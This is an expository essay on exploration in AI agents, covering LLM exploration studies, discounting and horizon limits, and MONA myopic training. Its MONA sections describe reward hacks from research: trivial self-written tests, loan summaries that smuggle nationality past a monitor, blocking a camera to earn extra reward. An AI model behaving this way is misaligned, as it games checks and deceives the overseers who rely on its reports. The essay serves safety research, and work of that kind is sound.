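In several measurements from 2026, language-model agents often settled too early or looked in too few places, even though they seem well equipped to explore. They have long memories, and many can reason about what they don't know.

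*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that repeatedly chose which of two partners should answer an arithmetic question. One partner was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 runs of 50 rounds. They tended to pick one partner within the first few rounds and stay with it, and in many runs it was the worse one. A standard algorithm that favours less-tested options usually ended up with the better partner. Always choosing the worse partner loses only about five correct answers in 50 rounds, but trying the other partner a few more times would also have risked little.

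These agents may lack the inclination to explore, or they may be bad at it. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the second explanation in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. They asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose batches of experiments in protein engineering, chemistry and materials science. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, but their choices stayed close to the candidates they had already tested. A stronger stated intention to explore did not lead to more novel choices, and telling the models to explore made no difference.

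Akke and colleagues attribute the models' narrow searching to what they call context-stickiness, a tendency to stick closely to whatever data is in the prompt. To test this, they gave models a statistical tool that could learn from past results and removed those results from the prompt. The models then explored about as much as a Thompson sampler. This is good evidence about the cause of the narrow searching, but it doesn't show that searching narrowly did much harm. Removing the results had mixed effects on performance, and some tasks may reward staying close to a good candidate.

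Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, found that models can re-test candidates too much or too little. Their simulated laboratory offers 160,000 candidates, most of which don't work, and a budget of 60 noisy measurements. On an artificial set of candidates, simple scripted strategies spent roughly 24% to 38% of the budget on re-testing. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 spent 75% to 94%. Gemini 3.1 Pro spent only 14% and often chose its winner based on a single reading. GPT-6.1 Sol, at 44%, was fairly close to the scripts. All five models ended up with a worse candidate than the scripts did.

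Re-testing also gathers information, so even the models that re-tested most were still collecting data. They seem to have re-tested because they had run out of new candidates to propose. On one set of real protein data, DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 2.4 different candidates per campaign. When Karim and Keon supplied a list of untried candidates, all three models re-tested less. A summary of past readings or a description of how the candidates worked made little difference.

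A similar remedy helps in text adventures. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) had a model generate several possible actions and then choose among them with an adjustable degree of randomness. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score in one set of games from 31% to 45.5%, with no further training.

Agents can also finish a task while learning little about their surroundings. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, had agents attempt tasks in text games and then quizzed them about the rooms and objects. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of its tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly. It did better on questions about where things were (63%) than on questions about properties, such as whether a box was locked (36%), which an agent may have to discover by trying the box. Qwen3-32B completed half as many tasks but answered 59% of the questions correctly.

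Liu and colleagues mainly blame weak incentives to explore, but their quiz doesn't test that explanation well. If an agent had no chance to observe a fact, the correct response is that the question cannot be answered. An agent that explored very little could therefore score well by admitting what it didn't know, and some of the errors may be overconfident guesses. It is also unclear whether these agents should have explored more, since a planner with no use for the box has no reason to find out whether it is locked.

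### Rewarding agents for looking around

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured exploration separately from task success. They put agents in simulated households, science laboratories and crafting games, gave them no task, and told them to find out as much as they could in up to 100 steps. The score was the share of important places, objects and possible actions that the agent discovered. Ordinary training on task reward lowered this score from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B.

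The training differed from Rentschler and Roberts's, which may be why this result looks like the opposite of theirs. Ye and colleagues rewarded each attempt separately, so a discovery could increase the reward only if it helped in the same attempt. This resembles the setting with one episode per task, where exploring for later attempts is pointless. Ye and colleagues' results are consistent with those of Jiang and colleagues, who trained the same Qwen3-4B model on linked attempts and preserved more of its varied behaviour.

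To improve exploration, Ye and colleagues added one training run for every five ordinary ones in which the agent had no task and earned reward for each new discovery. Qwen3-4B then completed 77.2% of its tasks, compared with 73.9% after task training alone. When it could also explore before receiving its task, its success rate rose to 79.5%. The model trained only on tasks did slightly worse when given the same opportunity, completing 73.5%.

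The exploration training also changed how agents failed. Agents trained only on tasks often got stuck repeating an action that didn't work. In their failed attempts, 63% of actions were repeats, and the agents never recovered from an error. With exploration training, repeats fell to 25% and agents recovered from about a fifth of their errors.

The reward for discoveries is effectively a curiosity reward, much like the temporary one that Byrnes proposes. Ye and colleagues apply it only during training, and the agent keeps the habits it learned when it moves to tasks that don't reward discoveries. Those habits are useful here, but they are also an example of what might remain after a designer deletes the reward.

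Stronger models may not need this training as the weaker ones did. When Ye and colleagues simply asked Claude Opus 4.5 to explore, it discovered 89.5% of what there was to find. Its notes raised the success rate of an untrained Qwen3-4B by 8.6 percentage points, while notes from the smaller models lowered it. These results show that Opus 4.5 could explore well when asked, but not how much it would explore by its own choice.

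Reward alone can produce exploration, but the evidence is strongest where the agent gives up little by exploring or gets many linked attempts to practise on. The agent that Rentschler and Roberts trained had no safe payoff to give up and learned from random actions that someone else had arranged. Norman and Clune found that agents usually learned not to explore when they had to gather their own experience and give up a guaranteed reward. A competent planner would have searched for the better arm in their bandit task, so the failure came from how the agents learned and gives no reason to expect a more capable agent to avoid exploring.

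This makes it harder to check whether a designer's restraint is working. An agent that leaves the untested button alone may have judged that the test isn't worth it, or it may never have learned how to use the result. In the second case, the restraint could vanish without warning. The models that Akke and colleagues studied had a tool that could guide their search, and they began to search widely once the old results were gone from their prompts.

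## Discounting the future

Information usually brings rewards later, so a planning agent that gives less weight to later rewards has less reason to seek it. The designer of an explicit planner can reduce that weight by lowering the discount factor γ, without having to find out what training has taught the agent. Tannira and Bettencourt work out how low γ has to be. In their version of the two-button choice, the presses never end, so only discounting limits how much the future counts.

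### The payoff that settles the choice

Suppose the safe button pays s per press. The untested button is good with probability ψ, in which case it pays 1 per press, and otherwise it pays nothing. Testing it once gives up s − ψ in expected immediate reward. If the button turns out to be good, the agent earns 1 − s more on every later press, so the average gain is ψ(1 − s) per press. The weights of the later presses, γ + γ² + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ). The test is therefore worthwhile when

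ψ(1 − s) × γ/(1 − γ) > s − ψ,

which rearranges to

s < ν, where ν = ψ/(1 − γ + γψ).

The number ν is the Gittins index of the untested button, named after the statistician John Gittins. If the safe button yields exactly ν, the agent has no preference about testing the other, and if it yields more, the agent doesn't test. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) describe the method as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

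The table applies the formula to the button machine, where ψ is 0.1. (These figures, like the others for the machine in this section, are calculations for illustration.)

| γ | Combined weight of all later presses | Gittins index ν | Does the agent test if the safe button pays 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | No |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.36 | No |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.53 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.92 | Yes |

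The agent switches at γ = 8/9, or about 0.89. At that value, the later presses have a combined weight of 8, so a gain of 0.05 per press exactly offsets the 0.4 that the test loses. An undiscounted agent with nine presses left also breaks even. For a discounting agent with only 20 presses left, the switch moves up to just over 0.90.

An untested button with an expected payoff of 0.1 can compete with a sure 0.5 because the agent can abandon a dud after one press and keep pressing a good button. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit with a Continuous Payoff* (2026) also defines the index as the highest discounted average reward the agent can get from an option if it may stop whenever it likes. With γ = 0.9, the best plan for the untested button is to press once, stop if it is a dud, and otherwise continue for ever. Pressing for ever has a discounted length of 10 presses. The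 plan lasts that long one time in ten and a single press otherwise, so its expected discounted length is 1.9 presses. Its expected discounted reward is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the index is 1/1.9, or about 0.53. Tannira and Bettencourt call the difference between ν and ψ, here 0.43, the value of information. It is a per-press version of the total used so far.

Gittins proved that an agent with a constant discount factor and no end date does best by always choosing the option with the highest index, provided that trying one option reveals nothing about the others. The same idea works without discounting if each experiment has a fee. Scully and Terenin describe an agent that has already found a prize of 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two closed boxes. One contains 14 with probability 1/2, the other contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. The agent can keep only one prize.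 A box's index is the prize an agent would already have to hold to gain nothing on average by opening the box, which is 12 for the first box and 13 for the second. The agent should therefore start with the second box, although the first would be better if it could open only one. Because the agent can ignore an empty box, a large prize can give a box a high index even when the prize is unlikely.

### Larger prizes

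This pull towards large rewards makes it hard to choose a discount factor in advance. Suppose the good button gives a reward of more than 1, while the safe button's reward and the chance of a good button are still 0.5 and 0.1, respectively.

| Payoff of a good button | Immediate loss from testing | Average gain per later press | The agent tests if γ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
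| 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

A designer who picks γ = 0.8 after studying the first machine will stop the test on that machine but on no other machine in the table. If the prize is more than 5, even an agent with γ = 0 presses the button, because pressing has the higher immediate expected payoff. The size of the prize matters only relative to the safe payoff, so doubling both leaves every threshold unchanged.

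Setting γ below 0.22 would stop the first three tests, but the agent would then also choose a reward of 1 now over a guaranteed reward of 4 on the next step. It could hardly carry out any plan that involves waiting.

Milder discounting has the same side effect to a lesser degree, because it applies to all future payoffs, not just those that come from information. Tannira and Bettencourt treat exploration as an investment. On the original machine, the agent spends 0.4 and gets back 0.05 per press, a return of 12.5% per step. An agent with γ = 0.8 requires a return of 25%, so it declines the test. It would also decline to spend 0.4 on oil that was certain to raise every later payoff by 0.05. A designer therefore cannot use γ to get an agent that does maintenance but doesn't experiment.

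The agent also loses more reward the longer it operates. Over 1,000 presses, an agent that never tests collects a reward of 500, about 50 less than the average for an agent that tests at the start. Tannira and Bettencourt note that impatience suppresses exploration and lowers lifetime payoffs, and that researchers have also observed this link in human choices.

### Harm that arrives later

An impatient agent discounts future losses along with future gains. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a loss of 100 that arrives 50 steps later counts as about 60 in the agent's calculation, and with γ = 0.9 it counts as about 0.5. Discounting can therefore make an experiment look better if its benefits arrive sooner than its harms.

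Suppose the first press of the untested button has a 0.08 chance of starting a leak that causes a loss of 100 after 50 steps. The agent's reward includes this loss, unlike the flood downstairs in the earlier example.

| γ | Value of the test without the leak | Weight of the expected loss | Does the agent test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.20 | less than 0.001 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Yes, narrowly |
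| 0.99 | 4.55 | 4.84 | No |
| 0.999 | 49.55 | 7.61 | Yes |

Here, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 causes the experiment the designer wanted to prevent, and lowering it further prevents the experiment again. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar example without uncertainty, a fork where the best branch is the same for very small and very large discount factors but different for those in between. The designer therefore can't assume that a lower γ is always more cautious. To know whether lowering γ would prevent an experiment or cause it, they would need a rough idea of when the harm would arrive, which may be one of the unknowns in a real experiment.

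Discounting also affects what the agent does once the harm has begun. In Tannira and Bettencourt's analysis, an agent puts off a loss as long as the loss grows more slowly than discounting shrinks it. If the cost of repairing the leak rises by 5% per step, an agent with γ = 0.9 always prefers to wait one more step, since 1.05 × 0.9 is less than 1, so it never repairs the leak. Tannira and Bettencourt compare this to runaway debt. An agent with γ = 0.99 repairs the leak at once.

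### Settling for the worse button

On the simple machine, one press reveals everything. Real experiments are usually noisy, so a discounting agent may start to explore, have bad luck and give up for good on a better option. Economists call this incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who can choose from a few prices and doesn't know how well each will sell, and who may never find out even by following the best possible policy. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, showed under general conditions that the agent's beliefs eventually settle, though not always on the truth. In some of their cases the best policy leads to complete learning. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, found incomplete learning in a general class of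 problems where the agent follows the Gittins index.

In a noisy version of the button machine, a good button pays 1 on 80% of presses, a dud never pays, and the agent starts out thinking the two are equally likely. The safe button still pays 0.5. A single payout proves that the button is good. Each failure divides the odds that it is good by five, so the first failure lowers the probability from 0.5 to about 0.167. With γ = 0.9, another press is worthwhile only while the probability is above about 0.169, so the agent never presses the button again if the first press fails. A good button fails on its first press 20% of the time, and the agent then rejects it permanently.

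With γ = 0.99, the agent continues until the probability falls below about 0.02, which takes three failures in a row. The chance of wrongly rejecting a good button drops to 0.8%. Raising γ makes this mistake rarer, but it remains possible for any γ below 1.

The agent can't correct the mistake later because pressing the safe button gives it no information about the other one. De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, analyses the same situation with a traveller who can cross long grass that may hide a snake or take a safe detour. The best discounted policy has at most two phases. The traveller first keeps crossing the grass, perhaps for a long time, and then takes the detour for ever. The traveller can switch only straight after a snakebite, and if snakes are rare, the traveller's estimate of the danger is too high at that point.

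This partly helps a designer who wants less exploration. Once the agent stops experimenting, it doesn't start again as long as its discount factor stays the same and it receives no outside information. Other designs lack this property. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) describes a school of research, following the mathematician Herbert Robbins, that prioritizes eventually identifying the better option over the rewards collected along the way. An agent built on that principle has to keep returning to both buttons.

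The drawback is that where the agent stops exploring depends on luck. The designer can roughly control how much bad luck the agent will tolerate, but not whether it ends up with the better or worse option.

### Small changes in γ

Goel, Khanna and Null (2013), in *The Ratio Index for Budgeted Learning, with Applications*, note that small changes in the discount factor can change which option an agent following the Gittins index tries next. On the original button machine, raising γ from 0.88 to 0.90 raises the index from 0.48 to 0.53, enough to turn an agent that never tests into one that tests immediately. When γ is close to 1, even tiny changes have large effects. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999, for example, multiplies the combined weight of the later presses by about ten.

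*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) reports an equally sharp change in simulated tasks. It compares a planner that values only reward with an agent whose objective also includes a term for information. Two of the tasks, a diagnosis problem and a bandit, require several observations before an agent knows enough to act well. At γ = 0.9, the two agents behaved identically, making about six observations in the diagnosis task and two in the bandit. At γ = 0.99, the agent with the information term succeeded more often than the planner, by 7 percentage points in the diagnosis task and 22 in the bandit. Most of the change came between γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99.

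So discounting can cancel the effect of something close to a curiosity reward, at least when the useful information takes several steps to collect. It had much less effect in a third task with only one way to observe, where both agents succeeded at least 99% of the time at every discount factor tested. Discounting seems to curb long investigations well before it curbs short ones, so it may not prevent a dangerous experiment that takes only a single press.

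How far ahead a discount factor makes an agent look also depends on how long each step lasts. *Action-Aligned Latent Planning for Versatile Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for robots: the effective duration is about Δt/(1 − γ), where Δt is the time between decisions. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second with γ = 0.98 looks ahead about one second. With the same γ and one decision a minute, it would look ahead about 50 minutes. An engineer who slows down the control loop but keeps the same γ makes the agent look much further ahead, perhaps without noticing.

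Tannira and Bettencourt mention a common interpretation of γ as the probability that the agent's work continues for another step. De Lara reads it similarly and translates γ = 0.95 into an average lifetime of 19 periods. On this reading, an agent that is unsure of its chances can be more patient than its average estimate suggests. For example, an agent might think the probability of continuing at every step is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.99. The average is 0.845, which is below the 0.89 at which the agent switches to testing. But the expected number of later presses is about 51, nearly all of them from the 0.99 case, so the agent tests. Averaging over different risks makes an agent discount distant rewards less steeply than near ones, which is one explanation Tannira and Bettencourt give for similar behaviour in people. A designer who relies on the threat of shutdown to keep an agent impatient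 would have to make the agent quite sure of that threat.

Some policies also do not depend on the discount factor, γ. Goel and colleagues describe one that alternates between exploring and using the best option found, with each phase longer than the last. Its total reward is within a constant factor of the best possible for every discount factor. An agent that had adopted such a policy would explore just as much after the designer lowered γ.

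### The discount in training and the patience of the agent

In most trained agents, γ is a setting of the learning algorithm, and people often choose it for reasons unrelated to how patient they want the agent to be. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts economists, who treat the discount factor as part of what a person wants, with reinforcement-learning researchers, who often treat it as something to tune. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a γ below 1 tends to make training with neural networks more stable, even when the real objective has no discounting.

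*Reward Tweaking* (2020) illustrates the compromise with agents trained at different discount factors but judged on their total undiscounted reward. Performance fell above about 0.99 because learning became unstable, and below that because the agents were short-sighted. The paper proposes learning a substitute reward, so that an agent trained with a low discount factor still maximises the long-run total. This would undo the restraint completely, so anyone checking the discount factor also has to check the reward. For example, if the substitute reward gave 0.95 for testing the untested button, an agent with γ = 0 would test it at once.

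An agent can come out of training more far-sighted than its discount factor suggests, even when its reward is unaltered. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a game in which an agent can cooperate or defect at each step. Cooperating loses 0.5 now and gains 1 on the next step, so it is an investment, like testing a button, though it reveals no information. An agent trained with γ = 0 should ignore the later gain and always defect.

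With a standard learning algorithm, the agents almost never cooperated. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Many of the resulting agents cooperated, even though the learners still used γ = 0. Learners that happened to cooperate scored higher, so the selection process favoured them. A company that trains several versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best long-term results could unintentionally have the same effect.

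Krueger and colleagues also found the problem without any such selection. In three of five runs, agents trained by Q-learning with γ = 0 cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. These agents usually repeated their previous action, so they tended to cooperate just as they received the reward for having cooperated one step earlier, and the algorithm credited that reward to the wrong action. Moving learners between copies of the game, so that none received the later rewards from its own choices, largely solved the problem there. It didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had produced faster and larger shifts in users' interests.

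In the game that Krueger and colleagues designed, cooperating always reduces the immediate reward. This makes the game better evidence than Rentschler and Roberts's bandits, which had no safe payoff to give up.

A designer who can't rely on the training setting has to measure the finished agent's patience. Watching it explore isn't enough because, as Tannira and Bettencourt stress, an agent that expects little from waiting looks just like one that discounts heavily. On the button machine, an agent with γ = 0.8 that gives the untested button a 0.1 chance of being good has an index of 0.36. So does a very patient agent, with γ = 0.99, that puts the chance at about 0.0055. The second agent would start experimenting as soon as it heard something encouraging. The designer can tell them apart by offering a choice between certain payoffs at different delays, where beliefs about the button don't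 matter.

Several groups have given language models such choices, usually as questions about money. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people did. But the answers depended heavily on the circumstances. Asking for written reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters more impatient and one with 8 billion more patient.

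Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked the smaller model to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline one to five years away. Only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. The best commercial models got at least 95% of these questions right. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models tested didn't respond to delays and amounts as any consistent discounting would require, so there may be no γ to measure for those models.

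These experiments don't show whether a model's patience matches the discount used to train it, because they tested finished models without varying the discount. They also concern choices about money over months, and a model that gives patient financial advice might still be hasty in its own work, or the reverse. They do show that the preference is easy to change. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) got reasoning models to choose later rewards by giving them future-oriented prompts. Rios-Sialer and colleagues raised the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4-fold by directly changing a model's internal activity, although stronger interventions made its writing worse. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) applies the same kind of intervention to questions about taking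 money now or later, which were not used to construct the intervention.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that developers should control time preference explicitly rather than rely on training to produce the right one. Their method could make a model more short-sighted as well as more patient. But if a prompt can shift a model's time preference, whoever writes the prompt can also weaken a restraint that depends on that preference.

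## Cutting the horizon

A planner that looks only nine presses ahead never gains by testing the untested button, because the eight later presses only make up the 0.4 that the test loses. With a horizon of ten there is one more press to profit from, and the planner tests straight away. (The figures for the button machine in this section are again calculations for illustration.)

A shorter horizon reduces the weight of future rewards, as a lower discount factor does, but it counts rewards within the horizon in full and ignores any beyond it. It therefore interferes less with short plans. A planner with a horizon of nine gives full weight to a reward eight steps away, while a planner with γ = 0.88, which also declines the test, counts the same reward at a little over a third of its size.

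The right horizon still depends on the size of the payoff from a good button. The table holds the safe payoff at 0.5 and the chance of a good button at 0.1.

| Payoff of a good button | Shortest horizon at which the agent tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 presses |
| 2 | 4 presses |
| 4 | 2 presses |
| 6 | 1 press |

As with discounting, no setting stops the test once the prize is more than 5.

Like heavier discounting, a shorter horizon can also cause an experiment. In the earlier example of a leak that does its damage after 50 steps, a planner with a horizon of 100 presses expects to lose 3.45 by testing, so it doesn't press the button. With a horizon of 20, its calculation no longer includes the leak, so the test is worth 0.55 again and the planner runs it.

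### Steps and hours

The threshold is ten presses, and how long those take depends on the agent. Suppose a designer lets the planner consider only the next nine minutes. An agent that presses once a minute has nine presses to consider and doesn't test. An agent that presses once a second has 540, and for it the test is worth about 26.6. Moving the first agent to faster hardware could therefore remove the restraint without changing the nine-minute limit.

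Speed matters here only because the faster agent also uses the good button more often. If the agent were instead testing a new variety of wheat, and the benefit came at harvest, thinking faster would not give it more harvests per year.

A planning limit counted in steps applies at any speed, but it covers less time as the agent gets faster. At one press a second, a limit of nine presses covers nine seconds, so the agent can't plan a job that takes a minute or take account of harm that arrives a minute later.

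The designer must also decide whether the horizon moves with the agent, so that it always looks nine presses ahead, or stays at a fixed point, such as the end of an episode. With a fixed horizon, the agent explores early and stops exploring near the end. If it remembers earlier episodes, a small change in episode length can have a large effect. With nine-press episodes, the agent never tests the button, but with ten-press episodes, it tests the button once, at the start of the first episode, and uses the answer in all the others.

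### Training one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) introduced Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*), which cuts the horizon in training to a single step and uses an overseer's judgement to replace some of the lost foresight. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward by behaving in a way its designer would not want. They targeted hacks that take several steps, such as tampering with a sensor and later collecting the extra reward.

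Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action *a* that maximises

r(s, a) + v(s′).

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and v(s′) is the total reward the agent can expect from the situation that follows. The second term is the agent's reason to prepare for anything. MONA deletes it, which amounts to a horizon of one step or a discount factor of 0. It then adds an approval reward, so that the agent maximises

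r(s, a) + A(s, a).

A(s, a) is an overseer's estimate of how much taking action a in state s improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model of people's judgements or a hand-written rule, but must make the estimate without seeing what the action leads to. In the training code, the developers split each recorded attempt into single steps before the learning algorithm processes it, so a reward for the second step can't reinforce what the agent did in the first. An auditor with access to the code could check that the attempts are split this way.

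Farquhar and colleagues used a causal diagram of this set-up to prove that the agent has no incentive to influence later situations or later rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the approval its current action gets, for example by misleading the overseer about what the action will achieve.

On the button machine, a one-step agent compares 0.5 for a safe press with 0.1 for the untested button. It presses the untested button only if the overseer's approval for the test exceeds the approval for a safe press by more than 0.4.

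### Three tests of MONA

In the first setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward first for valid, correct tests, however little they covered, and then for code that passed them. After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had produced an agent that wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting, it tested only a list already in order and then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The agent trained with MONA earned less reward in training, but its code did better on tests the researchers had held back. They trained ten agents with each method.

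In the second setting, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Each decision earned 1 or −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. MONA's agents averaged about that. Agents with ordinary training scored higher, although the monitor penalised almost nothing in either group. The ordinarily trained agents had learned to describe the same finances more critically when the applicant was English than when the applicant was Welsh. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, these agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores didn't change.

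Both of these tasks have only two steps, while the third, Camera Dropbox, allows up to 50. An agent on a small grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent is meant to push in one box, but it can hack the task by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in two. Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon from 1 to 50 steps and found that longer horizons made the hack more common. With poor approval estimates, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good results without hacking. When they changed the grid so that blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons became safe. This finding helps little in choosing a horizon if the designer doesn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

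*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact rates for two neural-network agents, taken from data released with the original work. It also adds a trial in which a learned overseer supplied the approval.

| Training | Blocks the camera and cheats | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

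The ideal approval came from a policy that already did the task perfectly, so the middle row shows what MONA can do when someone has already solved the problem. The learned overseer was a pair of simple classifiers, one estimating how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour and the other how likely it was to be part of a hack. Heath trained the agent with this overseer for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most configurations once. The absence of cheating in the bottom row is weak evidence that the overseer prevents it, since an agent that rarely accomplishes anything has few chances to cheat. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring back the cheating.

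### From hacks to experiments

None of these settings tested whether MONA reduces information gathering, but one can infer that it would from how the training works. Blocking the camera uses up steps and leads to reward only through what the agent does next. Testing the button lowers reward by 0.4 and also leads to reward only through later actions. Although blocking the camera changes the world and testing the button changes only what the agent knows, the training rule keeps the later reward from strengthening the earlier action in both cases. An agent trained with MONA should therefore learn to gather information for later use only if the overseer values it.

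This applies most clearly to experiments that sacrifice immediate reward. When exploring sacrifices none, MONA gives an agent no reason either to explore or to avoid exploring. The bandit agent that Rentschler and Roberts trained with no weight on later episodes still tried different arms.

MONA also doesn't make the training itself cautious. Learning algorithms try things more or less at random, and agents trained with MONA did try multi-step hacks during training, though the training didn't reinforce them. In one Camera Dropbox experiment, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always hacked, and training with MONA stopped it from hacking. This is good evidence that MONA changes the agent's incentives and doesn't merely keep it from finding hacks. But if one press can flood the flat downstairs, the agent could still cause a flood by trying that press at random during training.

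After training, the overseer largely determines how much the agent explores. Farquhar and colleagues proved that with ideal approval, the one-step agent is as good as the best far-sighted agent. If the agent's beliefs count as part of its situation, it also explores as much as that far-sighted agent. With 20 presses left, if the overseer's approval includes the test's full value of information, 0.95, the test is worth 1.05 to the agent, compared with 0.5 for the safe button.

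An overseer can even cause an agent to explore in ways the overseer never would. In a second theorem, the approval for an action is the reward that an expert would expect to collect after it, and the resulting agent does at least as well as the expert. For example, an expert might always press the safe button but be willing to switch if someone showed that the other one was good. This expert would never test the other button, but would average 0.55 per press after a test, compared with 0.5 without one. Over 19 presses, the difference in approval is 0.95, so the agent tests the button. If the expert would refuse to use the other button whatever the test showed, there is no difference in approval and the agent doesn't test it.

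An overseer who likes to see agents learn causes a different problem, because the approval acts as a curiosity reward. Suppose the overseer gives 0.5 of approval for any test. The untested button is then worth 0.6 to the agent, which presses it even when only one press remains.

If the overseer tries to improve its estimates by checking how things turn out, it can end up rewarding behavior it would not have approved in advance. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues passed each summary to a fixed copy of a language model, let it make the decision, and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write in a tone that swayed the fixed model, and the decisions again depended on nationality. With experiments, approval based on results would reward a test for whatever it revealed, including things the overseer would never have agreed to look for. If the overseer lets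 the agent finish the whole task and adds up the reward, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

Asking a better forecaster carries some of the same risk. The overseer might set up a prediction market, in which traders bet on how much reward an action will bring. Farquhar and colleagues point out that traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without ever mentioning the trick. Traders could likewise price an experiment's contribution to the reward correctly without mentioning the flat downstairs.

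### The length of a step

Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent gets a reward or a response it could act on. Running an experiment and then using the result therefore takes at least two steps, so a strict one-step horizon removes the incentive for all such experiments unless the overseer restores it.

Developers may define a step less strictly. If they treat a long working session as one step, and the agent reads the results of its commands during the session, it can run a whole series of experiments within that step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within one. They admit that nobody knows how small that is for a system much more capable than people.

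MONA can also run with a horizon of several steps. This makes the agent more capable, but the effects of the longer horizon are harder to predict because rewards outside the window can still influence the agent indirectly. For example, an agent looking three steps ahead has to anticipate what it will do at the third step, when it will be looking three steps further ahead. A longer horizon can also reduce the total reward. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead collects a total reward of 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead collects −91.

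An agent might also take the first step of a long plan by accident, or because that step happens to bring an immediate reward, and then be close enough to finish the plan. Similarly, if a visitor presses the untested button and gets a reward, a one-step agent will use the button from then on, though it would never have tested it on its own.

### What the overseer cannot foresee

MONA's main drawback is that it loses good ideas that the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder and saw how good it was only after the game. A human overseer would not have approved it in advance. Overseers seem especially likely to miss the value of experiments, since people often run them because they can't predict the results. An overseer could still give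 blanket approval to checks that use few resources, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a planner might do for itself.

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for agents whose strategies people can no longer follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

The MONA paper states that the method guarantees nothing about the finished agent. Removing an incentive from training doesn't remove a tendency that the model already had. Language models learn to predict one word at a time, but they still write coherent paragraphs because people planned the text they learned from. A model could learn a habit of experimenting from that same text. If a developer trained several agents with MONA and kept the best, the selection effect that Krueger and colleagues found could also bring back a longer planning horizon.

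### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, instead describe an agent that can plan as far ahead as it likes within an episode but can't affect anything outside a sealed room during that episode. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run. They extended the work in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

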